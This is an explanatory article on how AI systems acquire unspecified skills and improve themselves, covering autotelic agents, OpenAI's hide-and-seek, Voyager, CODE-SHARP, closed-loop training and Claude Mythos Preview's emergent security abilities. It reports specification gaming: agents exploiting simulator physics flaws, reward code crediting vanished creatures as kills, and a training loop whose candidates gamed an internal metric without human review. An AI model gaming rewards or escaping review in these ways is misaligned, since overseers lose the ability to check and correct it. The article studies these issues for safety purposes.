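# How AI systems improve themselves and learn skills nobody specified, and why it matters for safety

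## What it means for an AI to learn a skill nobody specified

Most AI systems learn what people set out to teach them. An engineer picks a task, such as translating French or spotting tumors in scans, decides how to score attempts at it, and has a computer adjust a program until the scores are good. In autonomous skill acquisition, a system chooses for itself which skill to learn, or finds its own way to learn it. A skill here means the ability to get a kind of result reliably, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Self-improvement, a related idea, means that a system helps make a better version of itself. It is recursive when each version is also better at producing the next, and in its full form, an AI builds its successor without people.

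Researchers have pursued both ideas for decades, mostly with small robots and simulated worlds. Both have become practical questions in the past few years because large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write down procedures for their own later use, invent exercises to train on, and do part of the research for newer models.

The safety concern is largely about having enough time for oversight, which means testing a system, understanding it and correcting it before it gains further abilities or goes into use. A company that trained a model to translate knows to test its translations, but it has no list of tests for an ability it never asked for. If AI systems speed up the making of their successors, as in the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described, people will also have to do this checking faster.

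### How people train a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, plus fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights. In supervised learning, people collect examples that pair an input with the output they want. A program runs the model on an input, measures the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. After millions of repetitions, the model does well on the examples and, if training has gone well, on inputs that weren't among them.

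Reinforcement learning uses rewards in place of worked examples. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup. A learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and acts. The surroundings change, and a reward function turns the change into a number. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the largest total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay. Engineers normally choose the goals and write the reward functions.

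Makers of large language models first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, then apply reinforcement learning, in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply the reward. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare the process to an assembly line staffed by engineers and data scientists, who prepare the data and design a measure of success for each stage. This training is task-directed, meaning that people choose both the tasks and the measure of success. The model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, so that it acts (for example, by running code or opening a file), sees the result and acts again.

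### Four things people can leave out

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot with wheels and one arm to bring parcels to a packing table, and it earns a point for each parcel that arrives undamaged. After some weeks of training, it slides flat boxes to the edge of the shelf and tips them onto its arm, a method no engineer had specified or thought of. This happens in nearly all reinforcement learning, since a reward measures the result and leaves the method open. The engineers still know what to test, because they chose the job and the score.

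Now suppose the engineers let the robot use its idle hours to practice whatever it selects. It practices stacking crates by size and, later, opening the loading-bay door. Nobody specified these tasks, although an engineer wrote the code that checks whether a crate is where the robot meant to put it. A task can also go unspecified because nobody chose it, not even the robot. For example, months of handling parcels might also make the robot good at undoing latches. The engineers would learn of this skill only when somebody looked, perhaps when a guard found the medicine cabinet open.

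A manager might instead tell the robot to keep the aisles tidy without specifying the **measure of success**. The robot then needs an evaluator, something that ranks one result above another, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a judging model or a person. If it builds an evaluator that counts an aisle as tidy whenever the camera sees no loose boxes, it can score well by shoving boxes behind the shelves. *OpenSkill* (2026) sets up this situation for language-model agents. An agent gets a task description and access to public documentation, code and papers, but no demonstrations, rewards or verifiers. It drafts a skill, tries it on practice tasks it has made itself, and revises it. The real tests are withheld until the final evaluation.

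Finally, the robot runs on software that determines what it practices, for how long, and which recordings it learns from. If the robot can edit that software, nobody has specified the **learning procedure** it ends up with. An edit that makes it learn faster affects everything it learns afterward, and possibly how well it makes the next edit. This is the sense closest to recursive self-improvement.

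People can leave out any of the four while supplying the rest. A robot that rewrites its own learning software may still work on parcels all day to earn points that an engineer defined. Much of the confusion in arguments about "autonomous" learning comes from assuming that if people left out one, they also left out the others.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Developmental robotics, which borrows from the study of how children learn, has long studied agents that learn tasks nobody specified. Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. They define a goal as a compact description of what to reach, paired with a function that measures progress toward it. A skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it. The agent looks at its situation, picks a goal, acts, stores what happened, scores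 itself with the goal's progress function and updates its policy. It can also learn from failures. If a robot aims for the left shelf but puts the crate on the right one, it has still produced an example of how to reach the right shelf.

Besides learning how to reach goals, such an agent could learn how to describe them, which ones exist, which to try next, and how to tell when it has reached one. Of these, Colas and colleagues require only that the agent choose which goal to try next. A warehouse robot qualifies if it picks from an engineer's list of five hundred crate arrangements and uses the engineer's code to check whether it has succeeded.

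That standard is easy to meet, as one of their own examples shows. At the start of each training episode, Agent57, a game-playing program from DeepMind, sets how much weight to give an internal reward for exploring relative to the reward from the game. Its makers never described this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if the mechanism that sets this weight counts as part of the agent. The label therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the agent, and it doesn't indicate who defined the available goals. In recent systems, people still define them. *HERAKLES* (2025) presents an agent that practices in a survival game called Crafter and uses the goals it masters as building blocks for harder ones, but the paper lists the agent's reliance on a human-supplied set of goals among its limitations.

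An AI agent that is free to choose its own tasks may still choose familiar ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to propose its own tasks. Over repeated runs it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models train on. When it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same one again. A four-billion-weight model from 2025 is poor evidence of what the strongest current models would choose. The paper's more general observation holds up better: an agent's instructions and design always limit its goals, even when it is told only to be creative.

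Agents that choose their own goals, called autotelic agents, are also hard to test. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a tester knows the reward and can hold back some goals for a final test. Colas and colleagues point out that an autotelic agent's range of possible behaviors may quickly become too large for the experimenter to list. Testers instead use proxies, such as how much of its surroundings the agent has visited or how fast it learns a task that people set afterward. Colas and colleagues would like people to probe each agent for its particular strengths, but how well this works depends on how well testers guess where to look.

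### Novelty that an observer can learn from

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. These products could be game strategies, aircraft designs or successive versions of the system. The observer tries to predict them, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products.

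- Novelty means that for any fixed $t$, however far ahead one looks, there is a still later product that the observer predicts worse: for every $T > t$ there is a $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- Learnability means that more history always helps: for $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

A system is open-ended only if its output is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is learnable, because a viewer soon knows the statistics of static, but after that nothing about it is new. A television that jumps at intervals to an arbitrary channel keeps producing novelty, but the viewer never gets better at predicting the next channel. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs would be open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but not to a mouse, which could learn nothing from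 them, or to a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find none of them surprising.

By this standard AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was open-ended. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and the experts could learn from them. Hughes and colleagues call it narrow because it could do nothing else. Under their definition, a system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month, so they count it as open-ended only for that period. Language models trained once on a fixed body of data are not open-ended, because an observer who has modeled the data has nothing left to learn. Fewer systems fit that description now than in 2024, since developers increasingly train models on material the models generate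 themselves.

The definition of open-endedness doesn't specify who chooses the task or the measure of success. People invented Go, and its rules determine who wins, so humans set both for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's play was highly novel, even though it had little freedom to choose its goals. Nachkov's agent had plenty of that freedom but produced very little novelty, so open-endedness and self-chosen goals are separate properties.

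Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*: a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. They define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward as the least information about the machines that an agent needs to choose well enough to earn it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

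Ten slot machines don't meet the definition, because identifying the best one takes at most about 3.3 bits of information and further play adds nothing useful. Zhu and Van Roy then construct a case that does meet it. There is an endless row of switches, each with a fixed hidden value that is negative on average. The agent can turn on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Turning on switches at random loses points on average, so the agent has to learn which ones have positive values, and there are always more to learn about. This proves that the definition can be met. But so far the definition applies only to bandits, and it assumes a given reward, which is missing when nobody has specified how to measure success.

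Evidence from a simulated society is consistent with their objection. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. Two conditions produced novel artifacts at higher rates than the Core condition, but the artifacts scored lower on complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68) and later artifacts built on them less, so the extra novelty was mostly noise. This suggests that showing a system accumulates skill requires showing that later work builds on earlier work, not just counting new artifacts.

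### Fixed and changing evaluators

Self-improvement, unlike novelty, needs a standard for judging whether the new version is better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) center their survey of 1,250 papers on this requirement, dividing the field by what happens to the evaluator. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In what they call open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the evaluator or the process by which it improves, and no fixed outside standard remains.

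The warehouse robot's improvement is bounded if the engineers' count of undamaged parcels determines which version of its learning software is kept, however many times the robot rewrites that software. If the robot also revises that measure, perhaps to favor speed over avoiding dents, the improvement is no longer bounded. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe bounded improvement. Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are, from proof checkers at the top to a model's own confidence at the bottom.

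Researchers use "open-ended" in different senses. For Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo is open-ended because its strategies kept surprising people, while for Chen and colleagues it is bounded because the rules of Go never changed. "Recursive" also has more than one meaning. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a company's design proposal without experiments, applies the word to any system that changes the process that generates its future improvements, even if the outside evaluator is fixed. This usage is closer to the ordinary meaning, in which each version is better at producing the next, and it usefully includes systems that speed up their own development while still being judged by a human test.

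Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme takes the objective as given, so a system can look healthy in every category while it pursues a goal no longer worth achieving. They acknowledge too that it lists each improvement separately. If a system improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, these would appear as three unrelated entries, although an overseer would most want to see the sequence. The researchers also note that companies publish only part of what they do, so any survey of papers misses the most advanced work.

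### Where a gain stays and who checks it

An improvement affects later tasks only if it is stored somewhere. The most temporary kind lasts for a single answer, as when the robot fumbles a parcel, adjusts its grip and succeeds, but stores nothing. Some methods adjust a model's weights for one session. Others change the harness, which is everything around a model that makes it an agent, including instructions, tools, memory and control code. The harness may include a skill library, where the agent saves procedures to reuse on later tasks. The robot's library might hold a note that flat boxes slide, with a short program for sliding them. Finally, developers can train the improvement into the weights permanently.

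Where a gain is stored matters for oversight because people can read some of these places and not others. An engineer can open a skill library, compare today's file with yesterday's and delete a bad entry. Nobody can read a change in the weights that way, though a developer who kept the old weights can restore them. Yang rates the typical risk as low for changes to answers, rising through memory, skills, instructions and weights to very high for changes to the improvement process. These ratings are judgments with no measurements behind them, and the survey gives a reason to doubt their order. Chen and colleagues worry most about a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share, because it spreads, whereas developers can roll back a bad update to one set of weights, so the number of systems that copy a gain may matter as much as where it is stored.

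The survey distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews every change before it takes effect. In the second, which covers most of the published work, routine evaluation relies on an automatic signal, while a person audits results and decides what goes into use. In the third, which Chen and colleagues call a closed loop, the system generates, tests and applies its own changes with no human review.

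The nearest thing to a closed loop in their survey is a system called A-Evolve-Training. It ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, in four rounds, with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, new candidates kept setting records on the system's internal metric without doing any better on the external one, and the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate. Although nobody reviewed these steps, people had specified the task by choosing the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

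### Whether current systems learn on their own

Dupoux and colleagues think that talk of self-improving AI is premature. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and switches between these without being told to. They argue that an AI model, by contrast, learns "essentially nothing" once it is in use. On their account, human experts handle its learning from outside, by collecting new data and building a new model when the world changes.

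They say current systems cannot select their own training data, switch flexibly between ways of learning, or sense how well they are doing. They propose, but have not built, a system with one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that uses signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to decide which component learns from what.

How far the argument holds depends on what counts as learning. If learning means that a deployed model's weights change through its own experience, Dupoux and colleagues describe most products correctly. They know of methods that adapt a model while it runs, but regard them as "minor variations over an overall rigid system". But an agent that saves a working procedure to a library and uses it later has gained a reusable ability, whether or not its weights change. Their definition gives little weight to such gains, which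 is a serious omission if we want to know what a system can do next week that it could not do today.

A-Evolve-Training is harder for them to dismiss. In that run, a program chose data, adjusted the training recipe and noticed that a metric had become unreliable, all jobs they assign to human experts. One run on one model, with an objective set by humans, doesn't show that AI can learn as autonomously as a toddler. But it makes their estimate that fully autonomous learning of broad scope is "probably decades away" look less secure than it may have in March 2026.

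In their blueprint, human designers would still write the fitness function, the overall score used to select among whole lifetimes of learning, and build the environments where the learning happens. But Dupoux and colleagues expect that the more freely a system explores, the harder it will be to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest auditing the controller and keeping the power to constrain it.

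### Four questions for every case

Since "autonomous", "open-ended" and "recursive" each have more than one meaning, it is safer to ask the same plain questions of every system.

1. Who chose the task?
2. Who defined success?
3. What did the system keep, and where?
4. Who reviewed it?

The list has no question about the method, because learned systems nearly always find some of their own methods, so the answer would rarely distinguish two cases. A change to the learning procedure falls under the third question, as something the system kept in its harness or weights.

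People chose Go as AlphaGo's task, the rules defined winning, its weights stored what it learned, and its developers tested each version before it played an opponent. But nobody chose the task or defined success for the warehouse robot that opened the medicine cabinet. That ability is stored somewhere in the robot's weights, and the guard was the first person to review it.

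## Hide-and-seek and Minecraft: skills learned in simulated worlds

In Go, a player can only place stones. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried the approach behind AlphaGo, training a system against copies of itself, in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. They rewarded agents only for hiding and finding, but the agents learned to build forts, break into them, and exploit a property of the simulated physics that the designers had not foreseen (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). In 2023, an agent called Voyager chose its own tasks in the video game Minecraft and saved a program for each one it completed. CODE-SHARP, a system from 2026, borrows from both lines of work.

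### The hide-and-seek world

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a play area about 18 meters square. A program generates a new layout for each game, with fixed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two movable ramps. Each agent is a ball that can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in their line of sight, within a 135-degree cone.

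A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders earn a point if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but nothing they do with boxes or ramps directly earns or loses points.

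The difficulty came from self-play. In the main experiments, all the agents shared one set of weights, though each acted on its own observations and memory. When the hiders improved, seeking became harder, and vice versa. Baker and colleagues call the result an "autocurriculum", a series of increasingly hard tasks that competitors create for each other.

### Six strategies

At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a fort. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to move a ramp up to the fort and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to counter this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

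By 380 million episodes, the seekers were bringing a box to the locked ramps, climbing a ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the fort. The researchers had expected the game to end before this stage. The "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort.

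The sequence of strategies depended on the training conditions. In one set of measurements, the default model took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes to reach the ramp defense. When the researchers sharply cut the batch size, the amount of experience used for each weight update, training failed to converge. When they varied the layout less between games, fewer strategies appeared, and some hiders just ran around holding boxes as shields.

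The score was a poor guide to what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defense against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. To track learning, the researchers had to measure how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They could do this because they already knew which objects mattered, but they expect such measures to become difficult and laborious to design as simulated worlds grow. They also found agents exploiting other inaccuracies in the simulation, including hiders who fled the play area behind a shield of boxes. An engineer training a warehouse robot in simulation would have to find every such flaw before using the robot in a real warehouse.

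### Agents driven by curiosity

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with curiosity-driven learning, which needs no opponent. In this method, an agent rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives more reward for rare ones. Other versions reward surprise, measured by errors in the agent's own predictions. A known weakness of these versions is that random static keeps producing reward, because the agent can never predict the next frame.

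How well counting worked depended on what the researchers had the program count. When it counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent traveled widely and moved boxes a great deal. When they added the boxes' rotation and speed, or used everything the agent could observe, both kinds of movement dropped substantially, box movement the most. With so many details to vary, an agent can presumably reach new states without touching a box. Random network distillation, a surprise-based method designed for rich observations, did slightly better than counting under the same conditions.

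The curious agents handled boxes most when a person had already decided that boxes were interesting. Baker and colleagues argue that self-play needs less of this supervision, and their evidence supports this, but it still needs some because people picked a game in which boxes are useful. The comparison also uses how far things moved, which only roughly indicates whether the agents were doing anything worthwhile.

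A better test of skill is whether the agents could use what they had learned elsewhere. The researchers set five new tasks in the same kind of world, replaced the last layer of the trained network, and trained it further on each task. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than curious agents and untrained ones at three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking boxes in an order they had to discover
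- moving boxes onto marked sites

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had passed behind a wall. Surprisingly, they also had no advantage in the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder. Despite having spent hundreds of millions of games building forts, they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were "entangled" in the weights and hard to separate from the game. The agents built forts reliably across random layouts, so fort-building counts as a skill, but a narrow one.

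Later work also automated the choice of world, though people still picked the game and defined winning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a set of game levels on which the learner falls far short of the best possible score. It trains the learner on the pairings of opponent and level where that shortfall is large. Over training, the walls in a laser-tag game became denser and the tracks in a racing game gained more sharp turns.

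### How Voyager works

Minecraft has no set goal. Players explore a randomly generated landscape, gather materials, and craft them into better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected the game to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, without changing the model's weights. Voyager received a text description rather than an image of the screen, and replied with JavaScript code for Mineflayer, a programming interface that controls a Minecraft character. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up on adding other kinds of input, describes the original as one agent that proposes tasks, one that writes code and one that acts as critic.

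**Proposing a task.** GPT-4 receives the character's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and surroundings, along with lists of completed and failed tasks. The cheaper GPT-3.5 adds questions and answers about the game, with a Minecraft wiki available for reference. GPT-4 reasons about the agent's progress and then proposes one task, such as obtaining a wood log. The program leaves out much of this information at first and adds it as the agent completes more tasks.

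**Writing code.** A separate prompt gives GPT-4 the task, human-written functions for basic jobs such as mining a block or killing a creature, and the five most relevant programs from the skill library. GPT-4 writes a new program, which then runs in the game. The next prompt includes any programming errors and messages about what happened in the game, such as that the character needs two more planks to make sticks. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.

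**Checking the result.** Another instance of GPT-4 checks the character's new state to judge whether the task is done. If not, it suggests what to change. The evidence is sometimes indirect, and in one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the character killed a zombie. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task and may retry the failed one later.

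**Storing the skill.** When a program passes the check, Voyager saves it. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar descriptions get similar lists. Voyager later uses these embeddings to find programs for related tasks. In 309 test lookups, the top five results included a correct program 96.5% of the time. New programs can also build on old ones. For example, a saved program for smelting iron calls another that makes a furnace if the character has none.

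Plan4MC, an earlier Minecraft system, had a library of skills that its designers defined in advance, whereas Voyager wrote its own. Agents for office work and programming now write their own skill libraries too.

### Voyager's results

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for running language-model agents: ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. They ran each method three times, for up to 160 iterations (rounds of querying the model). Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The table gives the average number of iterations before each method first made a tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

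| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The paper's headline figure of progress "up to 15.3 times faster" comes from the wood column. The comparison is weak because the rival methods were built for text tasks and the researchers had to adapt them to Minecraft themselves. Voyager also had only three runs, and it reached diamond tools in just one of them.

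The tests that removed one part of Voyager at a time are more informative. The number of different items Voyager found fell by 93% when a program picked its tasks at random from items it had obtained earlier, because many of the tasks came up before the character could do them. The number fell by 73% without the critic. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. A fixed list of tasks written by people also did worse than Voyager's own choices, but that list led step by step to a single diamond, so it was bound to do badly on a count of different items.

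Removing the skill library made little difference early on, as the table shows, but progress later leveled off without it. The researchers then moved Voyager to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly saved time. Making a diamond pickaxe took an average of 19 iterations with it and 36 without it.

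AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. So one agent could use skills that another had written down, whereas the hide-and-seek agents gained little from their own fort-building. Even with a good library, agents need time to complete a task. In *Odyssey* (2024), which gives Minecraft agents a broad library of skills, the success rate for obtaining a diamond rose from 21.7% after five minutes to 92.5% after ten.

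Voyager's developers also shaped what it tried to learn. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that the ultimate goal was "to discover as many diverse things as possible". They also banned tasks that involved building, placing, planting or trading, because the critic couldn't confirm them from a text description of the character. So Voyager never chose to build a house, which is the first thing many human players make. It did build one when people acted as the critic or broke the job into steps. The character also kept its belongings when it died, so it lost little by trying dangerous things.

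### CODE-SHARP: a system that writes its own rewards

Voyager depended on Mineflayer, about 13,000 lines of code that already knew how to walk, dig and fight. Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, removed that support. In their system, a language model invents skills and writes a reward program for each, and a small neural network learns from those rewards to play from scratch. The language model takes no part in the play itself, and its own weights never change. (Other systems go further and train a language model on exercises it has set itself.)

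Their main test was Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 built-in achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The researchers removed all mention of the achievements from the game's source code before the language model read it.

Each reward program has a condition for success and an ordered list of requirements. Each requirement names an earlier skill that can meet it. For a stone pickaxe, success means having one in the inventory. The requirements are wood, stone and a nearby crafting table, and if the agent has no stone, the program sends it to the skill for mining stone. That skill may in turn require a wooden pickaxe. Writing $\sigma$ for a skill, $s$ for the state of the game, and $u_i$ for the skill that meets requirement $i$, the rule for choosing what to do now is

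$$\mathcal{T}(\sigma,s)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{T}(u_i,s) & \text{if requirement } i \text{ is the first one unmet in } s\\ \sigma & \text{if every requirement is met in } s\end{cases}$$

The program applies this rule at every step, so if the agent runs out of wood, it goes back to gathering more. The network gets a reward for each skill it completes along the way, and for a new skill it has to learn only the last, unfamiliar piece.

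In each round, the language model proposes ten skills for the library and writes code for them. It then picks at most two, and a copy of the game-playing network practices them. A skill enters the library only if the copy's success rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The language model also proposes changes to existing skills, more often to those with low success rates, and the system keeps a change if the network then succeeds more often.

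After 100 million steps, CODE-SHARP's median success rate across the 22 achievements was 94.8%. Two earlier methods that also use a language model to propose goals, ELLM and OMNI, reached 8.1% and 15.8%. The averages were closer, at 67.2% for CODE-SHARP, 39.8% for ELLM and 39.2% for OMNI. CODE-SHARP made iron tools about 95% of the time, which neither earlier method ever did, and mined a diamond 16% of the time. But it never placed a stone or completed a night's sleep, and it beat zombies in only 13.5% of attempts, compared with 97.3% for ELLM.

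The zombies may point to a fault in the rewards. Bornemann and colleagues compared the reward programs with correct ones they had prepared and found that 9.6% of the skills in this game had a wrong test for success, all of them skills that involved killing creatures. The language model's code counted a creature as dead once it disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that wander out of view, so an agent could earn the reward without winning a fight.

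In a longer run on a larger version of the game, CODE-SHARP built up about 90 skills over three days. Two of them were moving to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine and placing a torch there. By alternating between them, the agent explored the mine, although exploration wasn't part of any reward program. A language model then combined the learned skills to attempt four long tasks. The agent scored 50.5 on these, compared with 47.9 for an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then tuned for each task. For both CODE-SHARP and the trained agents it was compared with, the researchers kept the character's health above a minimum so that it wouldn't die early. Even so, the CODE-SHARP agent reached the fourth level of the game in only 0.9% of attempts at the navigation task.

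### Did any of them learn something nobody specified?

| | Hide-and-seek | Voyager | CODE-SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | People | GPT-4, under a written goal and a list of bans | A language model, within categories and rules that people wrote |
| Who defined success? | People, through a rule about who can see whom | GPT-4 as critic, guided by examples from people | The language model, in code |
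| What did the system keep, and where? | Strategies, in weights | Programs, in a skill library | Reward programs in a library, and the behavior itself in weights |
| Who reviewed it? | Researchers, using statistics and recordings | The critic during play, researchers afterward | A judging model and a practice test, then researchers |

A skeptic could say that none of these systems learned anything truly unspecified. In hide-and-seek, people wrote the goal and the physics, and they put ramps in a world where climbing would help. The strategies all followed from those choices, and training only had to find them. Baker and colleagues say that the game has a bounded set of strategies and that agents would probably not get past the six already observed. In Minecraft, people told GPT-4 what kind of task to look for, and GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about the game in training.

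This is true, but if "specified" covers everything that follows from a set of rules, it also covers every good move in Go, including the ones that surprised professionals. Someone testing a system needs a narrower meaning, in which a skill is unspecified if nobody knew to look for it before the system showed it. Box surfing was unspecified in this sense, because the people who wrote the simulator had expected the strategies to end with the ramp defense and would have had no reason to test for box surfing.

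Voyager does worse by this measure, even though it had more freedom to choose its tasks. Minecraft's items are well documented, so a tester could have listed in advance nearly everything it might craft. Nobody specified the order in which it tried things or the programs it wrote. Those programs count as stored skills, but its 11 successes without the library suggest that much of the ability was already in GPT-4.

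To test how much such a system depends on what its language model already knows, Bornemann and colleagues withheld the source code of Craftax-Classic and gave the model only a description of the game's state and contents. CODE-SHARP still learned many of the simpler skills well, but it never produced working skills for iron tools or diamonds. The model had used the crafting recipes from Minecraft, which are different, and the network could not make up for the wrong recipes through practice.

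In all three experiments, people also made the more basic decision about what was worth learning, and the objection is strongest here. Chen and colleagues distinguish choosing what is worth evaluating from checking whether a result is good. Voyager and CODE-SHARP left much of the checking to a language model. But Voyager's designers decided that variety was worth pursuing, and CODE-SHARP's designers told the model to reject any skill that was too simple or too general to be a useful building block.

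The objection is weaker where the language model wrote the test for success. Nobody specified that a vanished zombie should count as a dead one, and the judging model didn't catch the mistake. Bornemann and colleagues found it because they could write a correct test for each skill and run it in a game whose full state they could inspect. Testing an agent that works in a company's email would be much harder, because no program can look up whether a customer's problem was really solved.

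## Claude Mythos Preview: a skill that came with general training

In CODE-SHARP, a language model proposed each skill before the network practiced it. Large language models also gain skills that nobody proposed, because training meant to improve one ability improves others. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It turned out to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them.

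### What Anthropic says about the training

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the model's security abilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". A second page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, called them "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, said at the launch that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities. The news site Cyberscoop, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS, reported the same.

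This means only that Anthropic did not make security a goal of training. It leaves open how much security material the model saw. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with no mention of security tasks. But the public web holds decades of bug reports and essays by security researchers, and any coding exercise in which a model has to work out why a program crashes is partly security practice. Like the warehouse robot's skill with latches, this skill was a by-product of training that supplied what it needed, although nobody was aiming for it.

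Outsiders can't check this account, because they can't inspect the data. Anthropic also had some interest in giving it, since people are less likely to blame a developer for a dangerous skill it didn't try to produce. Still, the account fits the other evidence. Anthropic reports that the model also improved substantially in software engineering, reasoning and research assistance, as one would expect if the security skill came from a general improvement.

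### Ten thousand vulnerabilities

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By May 22, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

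Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4%).

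Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious ones to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected more patches because its reports were recent, but it concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

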